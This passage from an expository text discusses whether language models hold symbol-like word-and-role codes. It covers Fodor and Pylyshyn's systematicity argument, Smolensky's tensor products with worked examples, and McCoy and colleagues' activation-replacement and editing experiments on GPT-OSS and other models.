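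Sah compared building with training directly by fine-tuning the same two language models on 12,800 arithmetic examples. They reached only 42.2 and 61.7 per cent accuracy on the problems that his compiled circuits solved almost perfectly, so the models clearly had room for a better solution than training found. But he trained only a small set of added weights for 400 steps, and a longer run or better examples might have closed much of the gap. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey still describes connecting such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

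## Symbol-like structure in language models

Loom works with explicit instructions because its designer chose its weights for that purpose. A language model's weights come from training, so it is less clear whether the model contains anything like structured symbols. A dispute from the 1980s still shapes this question.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and in 1988 they used it to attack neural-network theories of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they argued that these theories, unlike symbolic theories, lack representations built from parts.

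A symbolic system builds both sentences from the same three words with the same rule, so if it can build one, it can build the other. The meaning of each sentence depends on what its words mean and how they are arranged. Nothing in the general design of a neural network links the two sentences in this way, so a network might handle the first correctly and fail on the second.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are only an account of the hardware that system runs on, not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

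Correct behaviour alone does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. A lookup table with an entry for each sentence would respond correctly to two related sentences, but it would not explain why the ability to understand one goes with the ability to understand the other. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about internal representations, which researchers should test separately from behaviour.

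### Smolensky's tensor products

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). The simplest way to represent both is to add the vectors, which gives (4, 3). But the sum is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the network also has to record which word goes with which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the late 1980s. Each position, or role, also gets a vector. The network multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, an operation called the tensor product, and adds up the results. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). For "John loves Mary", leaving out the verb, this gives

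John as subject: (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary as object: (3 × 1, 3 × −1, 1 × 1, 1 × −1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Sum: (4, −2, 3, 1)

The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two give the subject, (1, 2), which is John. Half the difference within each pair gives the object, (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" has a different sum, (4, 2, 3, −1), and the same calculations return Mary as the subject and John as the object.

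In general, the code for a set of words f₁, f₂ and so on, in roles r₁, r₂ and so on, is

Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ is the tensor product. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers can therefore keep only two roles perfectly apart, and adding the verb would take role vectors with at least three.

The code is systematic because it uses the same vector for John in every role. Unlike in a written sentence, no part of (4, −2, 3, 1) belongs to John alone. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the words in such a sum are not really there, so they cannot cause anything. They also argued that a network can use tensor products but does not have to, so being a network does not guarantee systematicity.

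Smolensky (2019) argues in lecture slides that the second complaint also applies to symbolic systems, since they stipulate systematicity without explaining it. This seems right, because a programmer could write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". Symbolic systems are systematic when their designers choose rules that treat all names alike.

An experiment can partly address the first complaint by removing a word from the sum and checking what the network does.

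### Replacing activations with a formula

Smolensky showed that a network could use such codes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks do. The preprint appeared in August 2026, and its four authors, who include Smolensky, worked at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research. Their method works as follows:

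1. They guess which words and roles a network's activations represent, such as each word in a list together with its place in the list.
2. They fit the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to the activations. Gradient descent chooses the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the code to match the network's own coordinates.
3. They put the formula's output in place of the network's activations and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

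They began with small networks that reverse a list of up to six letters. An encoder turns the list into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into the reversed list. In each of ten networks, the decoder gave the right answer for at least 99.98 per cent of test lists when the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list. It usually failed when every letter had the same role, which discards the order.

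These results are not simply due to some formulas having more adjustable numbers. Roles based on each letter's two neighbours performed worse than roles based on distance from the ends, even though there are 729 of the first kind and only 21 of the second. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the formula without order worked reasonably well, so the method does not find the same structure in every network.

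### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. They looked only at the activations for the full stop after a list or sentence, which can carry information about everything before it. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from these activations, then gave the decoder the formula's output instead.

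For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either input. With more complicated sentences, it did better on the formula's output than on the activations it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96 per cent on the formula's output and 71 per cent on the activations.

McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations are a noisy version of an exact word-and-role code. That is plausible, but the formula receives the actual words of the sentence, so it restores any word that the model's activations have partly lost. High accuracy after a replacement can therefore overstate how closely the formula matches a particular set of activations.

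Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measure the fit more directly. For simple sentences, their word-and-role formula explained over 60 per cent of the variation in three language models' activations at the full stop, and over 90 per cent in models trained specifically to turn a text into a single vector. A good deal of what language models store at the full stop may therefore lie outside the code, although some of that remainder may not affect their behaviour.

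### GPT-OSS without its own activations

In the full-stop experiments, a newly trained decoder read the code, so they do not show that language models use it. For a stronger test, McCoy and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and let the model itself produce the answer. They did this for six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced all 25 sets of activations, from the input to the last layer, for every token in the part of the prompt that varied.

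GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with the formula's output as with its own activations. The gap was largest in arithmetic, at 2.36 per cent. The unaltered model's accuracy ranged from 76 per cent on syllogisms to over 96 per cent on four of the tasks.

The best formula assumed that each token's activations represent that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". A hand-written parser assigned these roles, so it supplied some of the structure in the replacement activations. The experiment does not explain how GPT-OSS itself computes the roles.

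### Editing a word or its role

If the code is a sum, subtracting one word's contribution and adding another's should replace the first word with the second. Let Sue be (2, 5), so that "Sue as object" is (2, −2, 5, −5). Subtracting "Mary as object" from (4, −2, 3, 1) and adding "Sue as object" gives (3, −1, 7, −3). The object is now Sue and the subject is still John, although all four numbers have changed.

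McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind to GPT-OSS's own activations. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. After an edit that replaces the 3 with an 8, it should answer −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. That average covers changes of word as well as changes of role. These are some of the results for roles alone:

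| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

When the researchers edited only a word's own token, changing the word usually worked almost as well as when they edited more tokens. Changing a role worked much less well that way, so information about structure seems to be spread over the later tokens too.

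A role edit might change only a word's position in the sequence, not its grammatical role. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth word to eighth. It moves between the same positions in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but there the librarian is not the object of the verb. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other.

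For these sentences, only the right edit worked, and it worked every time. With relative clauses, the wrong edits sometimes worked too, succeeding 39 and 61 per cent of the time in the worst case, so GPT-OSS's code appears to mix grammatical structure with word order.

### Whether the network uses the code

A close fit is weak evidence by itself, because a flexible enough mapping can make even a rock count as running a program. This formula is much more restricted, and its output has to work inside the network, so an accidental match is unlikely. The edits show that GPT-OSS responds to particular parts of the sum. They also weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection, since removing a word's contribution changes the answer as one would expect if the word were present.

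But the edits cannot show that GPT-OSS combines words with roles. It might store an unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "spy as subject" and another for "spy as object". One could edit such a table of pairs just as easily by subtracting one entry and adding another. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept the table as an explanation of systematicity, because its entry for "John as subject" is unrelated to its entry for "John as object".

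To tell the two apart, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. In one test, they fitted it to lists of letters that never had A in first place, though A appeared in other positions and other letters appeared first. The formula should still predict the missing pair if the network combines letters with roles in a regular way, but not if the network uses a table, because the other entries would give no information about the missing one.

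They confirmed this reasoning on networks whose codes they had built themselves. The formula fitted a table of random pair vectors very well but failed completely on pairs left out of the fit. The formula worked well on the left-out pairs when the network used a real tensor product code.

For the language models, the formula usually passed. In the full-stop experiments, it beat a demanding baseline in all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. The baseline is a decoder that knows which words are left over but guesses where they go, so it is right half the time with two missing pairs and one time in six with three. In GPT-OSS, the formula clearly beat the baseline on all six tasks except arithmetic.

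These results depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In a preliminary test of three language models, the formula's accuracy on missing pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. A formula with enough dimensions can itself become a table of pairs, and the penalty pushes it towards a shared vector for each word. The failure on random tables indicates that the penalty could not create regularities that the language model lacked.

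Arithmetic was an exception. Edits to its numbers worked 97.8 per cent of the time, but the formula did not reliably predict the missing pairs, so successful edits do not guarantee a shared code. GPT-OSS might encode a number differently in different positions, or the formula might have had too few examples, since the problems used only the 19 whole numbers from −9 to 9.

The formula can pass without identifying exactly which code the network uses, because several other proposed codes are special cases of it, and a formula with more detailed roles than the network's can fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues claim that GPT-OSS's activations have the form that calculating tensor products would produce, not that the model calculates them.

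### Failures on new combinations

The missing pairs were new to the formula, but the language model's training data probably included the words in many positions. Networks have done worse on combinations that were absent from their own training data.

McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network that could combine any word with any role should not make these mistakes.

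They suggest as an explanation that a network may develop a regular code only for the combinations it has encountered. They compare this to word2vec, an early system that stores one vector per word. Its vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, and training shaped each entry separately. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would not have fitted the pattern. Regular representations can therefore come from regular data, without any mechanism that would extend them to a new case.

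More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) examines a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained on many small artificial languages to teach it to combine words as people do. The paper reports that the network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and concludes that the challenge remains unmet. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reached a similar verdict. Both papers predate the preprint by McCoy and colleagues, so neither is a reply to it.

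*DecompSR* (2025) tested language models on spatial puzzles whose answers depend on a chain of steps. In one version, nonsense words replaced the familiar ones. The prompt gave five examples in both ordinary English and the nonsense vocabulary, so the models could work out what the new words meant.

| Steps in the puzzle | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
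|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |

A system that applied its rules to any symbol in the right role would do equally well in both versions once it knew the vocabulary, but the models may not have learned it from five examples. The large drop on one-step puzzles, where there is little to combine, suggests that this was much of the problem. Both models are well behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

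### Symbols and algorithms

McCoy and colleagues place their results between two older positions: that neural networks make symbols unnecessary, and that successful networks simply implement symbol systems. They favour Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them, and cite the 90.3 per cent success rate of their edits as evidence. That figure is hard to interpret, because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly. The failures on new combinations are better evidence that the networks fall short of symbol systems.

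Neural networks can be symbolic in what they represent or do, even though their parts are numbers that change continuously. Loom executes discrete instructions, and GPT-OSS has representations that behave much like words in roles, at least on short, regular tasks that a simple symbolic program could also solve. It is still an open question whether this extends to ordinary prose, where meaning is less tidy.

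Networks could compute algorithms even if the premise were true, though some people use it to argue that they cannot. An algorithm needs intermediate results that lead to one another in the right way, and these can be continuous quantities. The small transformers that add modulo 113 work with angles, and the transformers that perform regression improve a numerical estimate from layer to layer. Neither procedure needs the network to contain words, roles or any other discrete symbols.

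Symbol-like representations do not guarantee that a network computes an algorithm either. A network could perfectly encode the words and their roles in every sentence it receives, and then look up its response in a table. The encoding does not determine how the network produces its response.

In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the formula adds up separate contributions from each number in 7 + −6 × 3, and such a sum cannot represent the product of two numbers when both vary. The replacement activations therefore encoded the position of each number but not the result of the multiplication. GPT-OSS still usually gave the right answer, −11, so it must have done the multiplication afterwards, in activations that the researchers had not replaced. The word-and-role code does not show what algorithm, if any, the model used to multiply.
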